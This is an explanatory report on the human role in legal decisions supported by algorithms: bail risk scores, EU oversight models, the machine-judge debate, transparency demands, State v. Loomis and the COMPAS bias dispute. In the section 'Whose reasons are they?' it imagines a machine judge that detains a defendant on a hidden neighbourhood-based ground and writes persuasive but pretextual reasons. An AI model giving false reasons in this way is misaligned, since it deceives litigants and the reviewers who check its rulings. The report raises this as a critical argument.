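# The human decision maker in legal decisions supported by algorithms

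## How algorithms take part in legal decisions

Courts and public agencies in many countries use algorithms when they decide individual cases. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial may see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss his court date. An official handling benefit claims may open a file in which software has already compared the claimant's income with the legal limit. Since 2023 some judges have also used language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise files and draft rulings. The law usually still names a human as the decision maker. Much of the public reassurance about such systems rests on that fact, but it is less clear how much difference the human makes.

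In this report, a legal decision is a ruling by a court or a decision by a public authority that settles what the law gives to, or demands of, a particular person. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) gives administrative examples, such as whether a person qualifies for a social benefit, whether a family will need child protection services and whether an immigrant gets refugee status or citizenship. A statute is not a legal decision in this sense, because it addresses everyone, and neither is a police force's plan for where to send its patrols.

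The decision maker is the judge or official who has the legal authority to decide the case. This person's discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes in light of the case, varies a great deal. A pension formula may fix the amount to the cent, while a bail statute may list factors for the judge to consider but let her decide how to weigh them. Koulu points out that discretion lets a decision maker apply general rules sensibly to an unusual case, but that many people also see in it a risk of arbitrariness. Supporters of algorithms hope to reduce the arbitrariness, while critics fear that sensible judgment will be lost too.

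### Rules, scores and drafts

An algorithm is a set procedure for turning an input into an output, and it does not have to involve artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both programs that follow predefined rules and those that use machine learning as automated decision-making systems.

Fixed rules written in code are the simplest kind of algorithm to understand. Programmers take a legal provision, such as one that makes households below a certain monthly income eligible for housing support, and write it as a test that the computer applies to every application. Anyone with access to the code can trace a refusal back to the line that produced it. Decisions go wrong when the programmer has misread the provision, or when an applicant's circumstances don't fit the options on the form.

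A risk assessment tool estimates the probability of an event, such as a new offence or a missed court date, from records of past cases. Its developers collect files on people whose later conduct they know, look for features that tended to accompany the event, and give each feature a weight. In a simple tool, the computer adds up the weights of a new defendant's features and places the total in a risk band. American judges see the output of tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment in bail and sentencing decisions. In England, Durham's police force in 2017 introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending.

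Unlike fixed rules, such a tool uses weights that no legislator wrote, and its result describes a group. A figure of 30 per cent means that roughly 30 in 100 comparable people in the records missed a hearing. It does not show whether the defendant resembles the 30 who missed a hearing or the 70 who did not.

Language models learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next, and with that ability they can produce a summary of a case file, an answer to a legal question or a complete draft judgment. The draft can look like the decision itself, reasons included, whereas a risk score is one figure for the judge to consider among other things. Even a summary can affect the outcome, since a judge who reads it in place of the file sees only what the model kept. (Courts also use software to transcribe hearings and to anonymise judgments for publication. Those tools have little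 bearing on who wins, unless they make mistakes.)

### A bail hearing with a risk score

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 24-year-old man for burglary, and the next morning a judge must decide whether to release him until his trial. The court's scoring tool gives him two points for each of the two hearings he missed in the past two years and one for an earlier conviction, for a total of five. In the records used to build the tool, 30% of released defendants with five points failed to appear in court. The court's guidelines label that score "high risk" and recommend detention. His lawyer tells the judge that he was in hospital on the date of one missed hearing and has since found a job, neither of which the tool takes into account.

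The tool calculates a probability from the records. To turn that into a recommendation, people had to decide that 30 per cent counts as high and that a high risk is reason enough to keep an unconvicted man in jail. Another court could release him at the same 30 per cent and send him a reminder the day before the hearing.

In this set-up, called decision support, a system produces a score, recommendation or draft, and a human makes the decision. If the court's software issued the detention order without a human deciding the man's case, the order would be an automated decision.

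In practice, decision support is hard to separate from automated decision-making. The Durham officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output with too little independent checking. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. On this view, whether a system counts as decision support depends partly on how staff use it, regardless of what the rules call it.

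### Where the human stands

Human oversight is a general term for a requirement, in law or in an organisation's own rules, that a human monitor, review or be able to change what a system produces. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, described four forms of it in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper that preceded the EU's legislation on AI. The Commission meant them for "high-risk" applications, which it said might occur in areas of the public sector such as the judiciary and social security. It added that other forms were possible and that the right one would depend on the system's purpose and the people it affects.

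The strictest form is approval in advance, where the system's output has no effect until a human has reviewed and validated it. The European Commission illustrated this with an application for social security benefits, which only a human may reject. Software might compare the claimant's bank records with the income limit, find the income too high and send an official a proposed refusal. If the official noticed that the software had treated a one-off insurance payment as a monthly wage, she would grant the claim. The Commission's example concerns only refusals, so it seems to allow a system to grant clear claims without human review. That makes sense if the aim is to protect claimants from wrongful refusals, but less sense if the concern is public money.

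The official in this example and the bail judge are both humans in the loop, meaning that each must act before the output takes effect in an individual case. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, describes such judges as reviewing each output and deciding whether to override, disregard or defer to it. In the burglary case, the judge defers if she orders detention because the guidelines recommend it. She overrides the recommendation if she considers it and releases the man anyway, perhaps because the hospital stay accounts for two of his five points. She disregards the score if she sets it aside and decides on what she has heard in the courtroom. Disregarding is harder to spot because she may still send him to jail, and the court's statistics would then show "high risk, detained", just as they would if she had deferred to the tool.

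This form of oversight does not quite fit a risk score on its own. An official can validate a proposed refusal because it is already a draft decision. If the court had no guidelines attached to the bands, a judge given a probability of 30 per cent would have no proposed order to approve or reject, and would have to decide for herself what order to make.

With review afterwards, the output takes effect at once and a human can step in later. The European Commission gave the example of an AI system that rejects an application for a credit card. A bail system that worked this way would release everyone in the low band straight from the police station and hold everyone in the high band, and the judge would review the cases later. By the time she hears about the hospital, the man has spent a night or a week in a cell. Her review cannot undo that, whereas a mistaken refusal of a credit card is much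 easier to correct.

The effect of human review also depends on who has to start it. The Commission says that human review of the credit card refusal "must be possible afterwards". A bank could satisfy that with a complaints form, and then nobody would look at the refusal unless the applicant objected. The EDPS notes that people do not always know that an automated system has decided about them, and applicants who don't know have little reason to fill in the form.

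Monitoring means that a human watches the system while it operates and can intervene in real time or switch it off. The Commission had in mind a driverless car with a stop button, so the idea has to be adapted for courts. A judge at a bail hearing sees one score and can rarely detect a fault from it. A court administrator who compares scores across hundreds of hearings is more likely to notice one. She might see that the share of "high risk" defendants doubled in the week after a software update, and suspend the tool until someone finds out why. The judge has a smaller role. She can report scores that look odd, and she decides without a score while the tool is off.

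Designers can build limits into a system before any case comes up. The Commission gives the example of a driverless car that stops when visibility is too low for its sensors, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. A bail tool could return no score when the criminal record is incomplete, leaving the judge to decide as judges did before the tool existed. Its designers could also confine it to recommending release, so that only a human could propose detention.

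The EDPS describes a similar limit for welfare, where a system that checks eligibility should hand a claim to an official when, for instance, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody has built in a mechanism for passing the case to a human.

A court can combine all of these, with a tool that gives no score on incomplete files, an administrator who watches the totals and a judge who decides every case. The list specifies when a human can step in and with what power, but it gives little guidance on what the human should do with the output. Koulu makes this criticism of the EU's policy papers, which assume that oversight protects people without specifying what has to happen between the system and the overseer for it to do so.

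### Replacing the judge and assisting the judge

Scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether a machine could do a judge's job. What the judge contributes when a machine assists her is a separate question, though the two are easily confused. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, an article on the European approach, covers AI as the judge's assistant and AI as an autonomous adjudicator in separate parts. A 2025 essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for commentary on constitutional law, frames the question about assistance more bluntly, as whether the role left for humans is simply to control automation.

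Even if a bail tool should not replace the judge, having it assist her does not guarantee that she will supply what it lacks. The tool cannot hear the lawyer out or decide how much risk a community should bear for the sake of an unconvicted man's liberty. The judge can do both, and she has the power to ask about the hospital stay. But with forty hearings that morning and the words "high risk" at the top of the file, she may not use it.

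Suppose a tool is better than a judge at the part of the job that consists of prediction. In 100 hypothetical bail cases, the tool's recommendation is wrong in 20, and a judge working without it would be wrong in 25. We would still need to know how often the judge would be wrong after seeing the recommendation and making the final decision.

If she follows it every time, the 20 errors remain and she has added nothing to its accuracy. If she overrides it in ten cases, and in seven of them the tool was wrong, she removes seven errors and introduces three. The total falls to 16, which is better than either the judge or the tool achieves alone. If the tool was wrong in only three of the ten, she removes three errors and introduces seven, and the total rises to 24. The two figures from the contest, 20 and 25, are the same in each of these scenarios. They give no hint of which one will come about,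 because that depends on which cases she picks for an override, and the only way to find out is to study judges who work with such tools. (Even the counting is hard in a real court. Nobody learns whether a man would have come back for his hearing if he spent the time in jail.)

Accuracy is only part of what a judge might contribute. Even if an algorithm exactly forecast a 30 per cent risk, someone would still have to decide whether that was enough to detain a person, give that person reasons, and answer for the order. Koulu asks what would be lost if human decision makers became human overseers. Deciding whether machines could replace judges would not answer her question, which assumes that judges keep their jobs.

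## Can a machine replace the judge? The debate from the 1970s to 2019

Computers were first used in legal decisions to calculate benefits, where much of the work is arithmetic. Norway was already doing this in the 1970s. Such a program only applies the formula in the statute, and hardly anyone would call it a judge. But much other legislation also specifies what follows when certain conditions hold, and in the 1980s a group of computer scientists tried to find out how widely the same method could be applied.

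### A statute as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of Britain's 1981 citizenship law into Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. They chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and the courts had not yet produced much case law on it.

Under its first provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother was a British citizen or was "settled" in the country. The team turned this into a rule which concludes that person x is a citizen if four conditions are met: x was born in the UK, x was born on or after the day the Act took effect, some person z is x's parent, and z was a citizen when x was born. A second rule does the same for settled parents. The programmers also had to write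 down things every human reader already knows, such as that a parent is either a mother or a father.

The program answers a question by working backwards. If the user wants to know whether Peter is a citizen, it finds a rule with that conclusion and checks the conditions one by one. Some conditions have rules of their own. Section 50 of the Act, for example, defines "settled", so the program replaces the word with the conditions listed there. When it reaches something that no rule defines, such as Peter's date of birth, it prompts the user for it. In the published example, Peter was born in the UK in May 1983, four months after the Act took effect, and his father William qualified as a citizen. The program confirmed that Peter was also a citizen and could display the rules that led to the answer.

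The translation took several attempts because later sections of the Act kept forcing changes to the rules written for earlier ones. Section 50 counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether a man is a child's parent can therefore depend on the date, so every rule that mentioned a parent had to be changed. There was also a gap in the Act itself, which treats an abandoned newborn as a citizen unless someone shows that the child doesn't qualify, but makes no provision for parents who are found later and are neither citizens nor settled.

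Repairs like these are tedious, but a patient programmer can usually finish them. Terms such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" are harder, because the Act doesn't define them. Legal theorists call such terms open-textured because their meaning is clear in many cases, but nobody has settled in advance how they apply to the rest. Suppose an applicant misses a deadline because she is ill. A programmer could add a rule that illness is a reasonable excuse, but that rule would also excuse someone with a cold. He could add a minimum severity, but the rule still wouldn't cover an applicant who was nursing her dying father. Each new rule settles a few more cases, but legislators write "reasonable" to cover the cases they haven't thought of.

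When a condition was vague, Sergot and colleagues' program assumed that it held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". An official still has to judge Peter's character. The team suggested that rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases might help, though they wouldn't cover every case, and stressed that they had not attempted the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

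Even a numerical rule such as a speed limit leaves choices to the programmer. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, recounts an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. They had to decide, for example, whether to ticket minor infractions and whether to count a cluster of violations as one. For the same driving scenario, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. The different instructions explain part of that gap, but results also varied widely among programmers with identical instructions, with a standard deviation of about 453 tickets within the "letter" group.

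### D'Amato's computer judge

The team first wrote its program in the summer of 1983. Six years earlier, the law professor D'Amato (1977) had proposed going much further. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, he assumed for the sake of argument that legal theorists had made the law completely determinate, so that every set of facts had one correct result. He then asked what society would gain or lose if a computer delivered that result.

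His machine would learn from cases, whereas the nationality program applied rules. Researchers would enter the relevant facts of reported cases along with who won, and the computer would use regression, a statistical technique, to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome. A lawyer would then type in the facts of a new case and get a number, which would be positive if the plaintiff wins, negative if the defendant wins, and near zero if the case is close. A jury or some other body would still have to find the facts, since no computer could tell what had happened. D'Amato was willing to let that body also decide whether a driver had behaved "reasonably" and feed the answer in. As with Peter's character, a human would answer the open-textured question, and the computer would have little to decide in a case made up mostly of such questions.

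He suggested starting with disputes over how a case should run (procedure), which court may hear it (jurisdiction) and which state's law applies (choice of law). Litigants spend heavily on these questions, often to wear the other side down, and he thought most people would prefer a cheap, prompt answer to a perfect one. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to start, because an American jury can protect a defendant by acquitting against the letter of the law, which a computer bound to follow the law could not do.

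D'Amato expected the computer to be impartial as well as to save money. A judge may unconsciously favour litigants with a deferential manner, but a computer would ignore manner unless somebody programmed it in. However, the regression is fitted to the rulings of the same judges whose biases D'Amato wanted to escape. If those judges favoured deferential people, leaving deference out of the data does not remove its effect on who won, and the regression can attribute that effect to any recorded fact that tends to accompany deference.

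D'Amato conceded that his system would freeze the law. In one of his examples, *Wilcox v. Wilcox*, all the parties came from Wisconsin, but the car accident happened in Nebraska, whose law would probably have barred the injured passenger's claim. A long line of Wisconsin precedents applied the law of the place of the accident, but the state's supreme court overruled them and applied Wisconsin law. A computer loaded with the earlier cases would have rejected the passenger's claim. D'Amato replied that legislatures can also change the law, and that they do so for the future, whereas a court that changes course upsets the expectations of someone who relied on the old rule. An insurer that had set its premiums by the old rule would agree, but the passenger would have lost the case, and any later statute would have helped only future claimants.

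### Judging the output

Four decades later, Volokh (2019) made the most direct case for replacement in *Chief Justice Robots*. He argued that if engineers one day build a program that writes legal briefs as well as lawyers do, the same technology could be used to build judges. In his view it doesn't matter whether the program thinks, or how it works inside, as long as its decisions are good enough.

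Volokh proposed a blind contest to test whether a program could replace a judge. The program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in ten cases, and a panel of experts would assess how persuasive each opinion is without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge, because it would be replacing average judges. Volokh reasons that an expert who is truly persuaded by an opinion believes its result is correct, and that it would be odd for her to add that its author is bad at judging. When he wrote, no program could enter such a contest. Since 2023, researchers have been able to compare language models with real judges.

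His argument has practical attractions. A machine that decides quickly and cheaply could open the courts to people who can't afford them now. It is also easier to check for prejudice than a person is. Testers can give it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and erase the first version from its memory in between, whereas no human judge can reliably forget it.

Some critics object that a machine could not really follow the law, whatever it wrote. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagined the discovery that the head of the US Supreme Court was a machine. In the passages that Volokh quotes, they argue that people learn to follow rules by growing up in a community that uses them, and that a true rule-follower must also feel bound by the rule. On their account, an AI has had no such upbringing and does not feel bound. Volokh answers with two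 imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh would appoint Robby. He likewise argues that litigants need compassionate judgments, and that a compassionate judge is one way to get them.

In *Re-engineering justice?*, Morison and Harkens (2019) regard the legal process as an essentially social activity, and therefore doubt that algorithms could ever reproduce judging "properly understood". On this view, the blind contest leaves out much of what it is supposed to test, because it compares only texts and not the arguments and questioning in court that came before them. But if judging is social by definition, no machine can do it, and Volokh could reply that he only wants sound rulings and doesn't mind what the process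 is called. To answer him, they would need to show that litigants get something from the social activity besides the ruling. Volokh himself allows that if the public refuses to accept machine judges, that may be reason enough not to have them.

### Whose reasons are they?

Volokh insists on written opinions, since nobody would trust a machine's verdicts without reasons. But the reasons in the opinion need not be the ones that produced the result. He points out that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness, and look for a justification afterwards.

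An objection to this view is that giving reasons is part of deciding. A judge who tries to write down why she is detaining a man may find that her explanation doesn't hold up, and release him. Volokh's own design answers this objection fairly well. His machine would write arguments for every possible result and then choose the result with the most persuasive argument, so the reasons would settle the outcome. But a machine could also pass his contest by choosing the outcome on some other ground and then writing the best defence it can.

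Suppose a machine detains the burglary defendant who missed two court hearings, one of them while he was in hospital. Its actual ground is that people from his neighbourhood often fail to appear, but it writes a polished opinion about the two missed hearings. If his lawyer then produced the hospital record, a judge who meant what she wrote would have to reconsider. The record does not affect the machine's actual ground, and the machine can write an equally polished opinion that no longer relies on the hearing he missed while in hospital.

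A tougher contest could catch some of this. The panel could resubmit the case with the hospital record added and see whether the outcome ever changes, just as Volokh would vary the defendant's race. It could also check whether a principle announced in one opinion still holds in the next fifty. Both checks still test output, so the argument from reasons doesn't defeat Volokh's basic principle, but it is a strong objection to a contest in which experts read ten opinions one at a time.

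Pasquale's *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) argues that a legitimate legal order requires a responsible person to express the reasons for its judgments in language. On this view, a machine could beat every judge in the country in a contest of this kind, however tough, without meeting the requirement. One of his examples is a fine that a red-light camera imposes and a computer deducts from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. No individual official's bias affects the fine, but somebody wrote the software and decided what counts as running a red light. Automation has moved the responsibility from officials to programmers, whom the driver will never meet. Volokh also values a judge's sense of responsibility, but as a means to sound results, whereas Pasquale considers it a condition of having law at all.

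### The Estonian robot judge

In 2019 the debate over replacing judges seemed to gain a real case. That March, *Wired* magazine reported that an Estonian team was designing an AI system to decide claims of up to €7,000, starting with contract disputes. The system would analyse the documents that the parties uploaded and reach a first decision, which they could appeal to a human judge. Crootof opened her article with this case, relying on the *Wired* report.

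Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied the story in a 2022 statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. It said that there had been no such project and that it was not developing a robot judge to replace human judges in small claims or general court proceedings. It also said that it was looking for procedural steps to automate, which is closer to the first stage D'Amato had in mind.

### From replacement to assistance

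By then many scholars had lost interest in full replacement, partly because machine assistance had already arrived. *Judge v robot?* quotes an interview in which Chief Justice Roberts was asked whether he could foresee smart machines assisting with fact-finding or even with decisions. He replied that "it's a day that's here". Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, expected hybrids of humans and machines, and thought American courts would absorb AI and survive. Pasquale also recommends software that complements lawyers' skills, and does not object to a chatbot that issues fishing licences.

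The claim that a machine may help the judge needs its own argument, even if we accept that a machine should not be the judge. Pasquale's case for complementary software is mainly about lawyers in civil practice. If a lawyer relies on a bad search result, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to expose it. A judge who relies on a bad recommendation has no opponent to do this, and the parties may not know what she relied on.

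The early writers had already noticed that a machine meant to assist judges might end up deciding cases. For cases that turn on public policy, D'Amato proposed that a judge should second-guess the computer, and he expected the reviewing court to adopt guidelines on when it could overrule the machine. Volokh goes further and treats assistance as a test, arguing that if judges keep adopting an AI's draft opinions, the AI should be allowed to decide. That inference works only if judges adopt the drafts because they find them convincing, since judges who sign out of habit or for lack of time would produce the same record of adopted drafts.

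Several scholars challenged the comfortable view of assistance. Morison and Harkens pointed to the problems that remain once algorithms enter the human process of judging. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, warned that a hybrid of human and machine could be worse than either alone if its designers struck the wrong trade-offs. Crootof, who cites their warning, calls such hybrids "cyborg justice". She accepts that they might combine the strengths of both, but thinks they might also magnify the weaknesses. One danger is automation bias. Another is that judges follow the system inconsistently, which makes rulings less predictable than they were without it. People usually learn how far to trust a tool by watching it fail, but in court those failures affect litigants. Her examples of misplaced trust come from aviation and air defence, where operators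 may have only seconds to react. She concedes that a court can adjourn, so the comparison suggests a danger but doesn't show how large it is.

Crootof mainly argues that D'Amato's frozen precedents can return even though the judge stays on the bench. Once programmers turn a rule into code and agencies build their routines around it, she thinks changing the code may be as hard as changing a statute. A system trained on past decisions also goes out of date unless somebody pays to retrain it. Crootof calls this technological-legal lock-in. She accepts that a society may sometimes want lock-in, as when it makes a constitution hard to amend. Her account is a prediction supported by analogies, such as Amazon's recruiting program, which learned from past hiring to rate women lower.

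Crootof argues that judicial overrides are not enough when a system falls behind social norms, because hybrid systems reserve overrides for exceptional cases, while a change in norms makes the unfair result common. For example, a bail tool might count every missed hearing alike in a community that has gradually come to excuse parents who miss court for lack of childcare. The judge would have to depart from the recommendation repeatedly, and Crootof expects judges who face more criticism for departing than for following to lean towards following. In *Wilcox* the Wisconsin court changed the rule for everyone in a single judgment, whereas a bail judge who overrides the tool changes the result only for the parent in front of her, and the tool still scores the next parent the old way.

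## The demand for transparency, 2008 to 2018

Between about 2008 and 2018, legal scholars put much of their effort into problems caused by the secrecy of algorithms. For example, a lawyer who wants to argue that a bail tool is unfair to parents without childcare first has to find out how the tool counts missed hearings, and the company that sells it may refuse to tell her. Scholars asked for transparency, meaning disclosure of how a system works or of the data and logic behind a particular output. They hoped that people who could see a mistake would be able to get it corrected.

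People who demanded transparency did not all want the same information. In the hypothetical burglary case, the defendant's lawyer might ask for the source code, which an expert could read and run. She might ask for the system's general logic, including which features the tool uses and roughly how much each one matters for anyone it scores. She might want the reasons for one output, such as that four of the defendant's five points came from missed hearings and one from an earlier conviction. Or she might want evidence of accuracy and bias, such as how often people with five points failed to appear, and whether the tool overestimates the risk for some groups more than others.

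One kind of information can't replace another. Once the lawyer knows that each missed hearing counted two points against her client, she can bring the hospital record to court, but she still doesn't know whether two points is a sensible number. She could learn that from thousands of past outcomes, but they wouldn't show that a clerk had typed another man's conviction into her client's file.

### Audit trails and tests

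In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and other benefits. It issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, many because programmers had mistranslated the rules into code. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent a year later. At one point the system asked applicants whether they were beggars. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) used failures like this one to argue that automation had undermined two protections of American administrative law.

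An agency must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. When the agency decides one person's case, due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles that person to notice and a chance to be heard. A programmer who miscodes a rule in effect makes a new one without public comment. A claimant who then loses her food stamps can't tell whether the system has the wrong income for her or the wrong rule for the whole state, which she needs to know to prepare for a hearing.

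Citron wanted automated systems to keep audit trails that record the facts and rules behind every small step, so that agencies could give claimants actual reasons. She also wanted vendors to publish their source code, with possible exceptions for programs such as the "No Fly" list of suspected terrorists. She thought agencies should test the software on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, both before launch and whenever policy changed.

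She did not expect disclosure to be enough, so she also proposed training hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer's findings. She thought decisions that call for discretion should stay with humans.

American courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against the errors it is likely to prevent, and expert testimony about software looks very expensive in a dispute over one child's Medicaid. Citron replied that the calculation should include everyone else the same bug affects. If an expert in one case finds a miscoded rule, the agency can correct thousands of others.

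Her tests work because the statute supplies the right answer. No statute can settle whether a particular borrower will repay a loan, so testers can only compare credit scores with what large numbers of borrowers later did. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, observed that American credit law concentrated on people's credit histories and neglected how companies turn those histories into scores. They proposed that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorise them. Both are necessary. A borrower can spot a false entry in her own file, but she can't tell from it that the system rates people like her too low, which a regulator with thousands of files can discover.

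### A right to explanation in EU law

In Europe the argument was about the wording of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018. Organisations that make solely automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, in the Regulation's explanatory preamble, goes further and mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

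Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, concluded that the EU's new data protection law would effectively let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision after it is made. Only a recital mentions the second kind, and recitals are not binding. Lawmakers had considered putting a right to such an explanation in the binding articles but left it out. On this reading, a claimant whose benefits the software had refused could learn that it uses income and household size, but not that it had wrongly counted her insurance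 payment as a monthly wage.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that "meaningful" information must mean something to the person who receives it, and must at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the system can be neatly separated from the decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone with a complete account of it can apply it to her own data and work out her result.

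The drafting history supports Wachter and her co-authors' reading, but that reading leaves people with very little information for contesting a decision. Someone who doesn't know about the insurance payment, for example, would find it hard to contest a refusal. The EU's highest court did not settle until 2025 what organisations must tell people.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which a secret formula contributed to a human judge's decision. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the shooting charges into account.

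Before the sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS takes information from a person's criminal file and an interview, and compares it with data on other offenders. Three bars show the person's risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

The report cautioned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

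Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check his COMPAS score because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. He also had a right to an individual sentence, whereas the score described a group. Finally, COMPAS took his sex into account.

On accuracy, Loomis relied on an earlier case in which a court had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report. The report contained 21 questions with his answers, one of which gave the number of his earlier arrests as twelve. He could correct a false answer, or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

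That gave Loomis little of what scholars had been asking for. He got no source code, and Northpointe's published guide gave him only part of the general logic, that the scores depend largely on criminal history. He saw what went into his own score but not how much each item contributed, so a man who confirms that he has twelve arrests still doesn't know whether they raised his score by one point or five. Studies from New York and California had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory, though an earlier Californian study had not, and Wisconsin had yet to complete its own.

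The secrecy also hindered Loomis's claim about sex. He thought the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared him with other men. The court rejected the claim without establishing who was right. It reasoned that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

The court accepted that using a score could violate the right to an individual sentence if the score were the determinative factor. It relied on judges' freedom to disagree with the score to prevent this. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to depart from such assessments in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected judges to exercise discretion in the same way. It barred judges from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They could consider a score when deciding whether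 an offender could live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the determinative factor, and they had to name other factors that independently supported the sentence.

The court also required a written warning in every report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning has to cover five points:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
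- The scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not yet validated it on its own population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The developer designed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

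In this arrangement, human discretion stands in for disclosure. Loomis could not find out whether the weights were sound, but the judge was free to give the score less weight, and the court considered that sufficient. To know how much less, however, a judge needs a good deal of the information that Northpointe withheld. Suppose a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, and the judge has read that some studies raise questions about minority offenders. She might treat the eight as a seven, treat it as a four or leave it alone, and the warning gives her no help in choosing. (Some critics would later argue that the court had put the safeguard in the wrong place altogether.)

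The court also had to take the trial judge's word for how he had used the score, because nobody could repeat the hearing without it. At sentencing he had named the risk assessment among his reasons. At a later hearing he said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it, and the supreme court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". That may be true, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer conceded that he would not be challenging the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

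All seven justices upheld the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), and two wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to check. Justice Abrahamson admitted that the court had not understood the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet a majority had refused a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required judges to set out the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

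Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. Equivant, the developer, was happier with the outcome. Its notice on the ruling, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, repeated the finding that the company's scores had not been determinative, even though judges are supposed to find them useful.

### The dispute over bias in COMPAS

The court's warning about minority offenders drew partly on a study that the news organisation ProPublica had published two months earlier. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk" and found that the tool's mistakes differed between Black and white defendants.

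Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. By that measure, the tool treated the two groups much alike. The last row of the table shows this kind of comparison.

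| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new charge, share rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those with a new charge, share rated lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new charge | 63% | 59% |

Both sides had their figures right. To see how this is possible, suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group "high risk", of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, since 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk reoffend. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 per cent.

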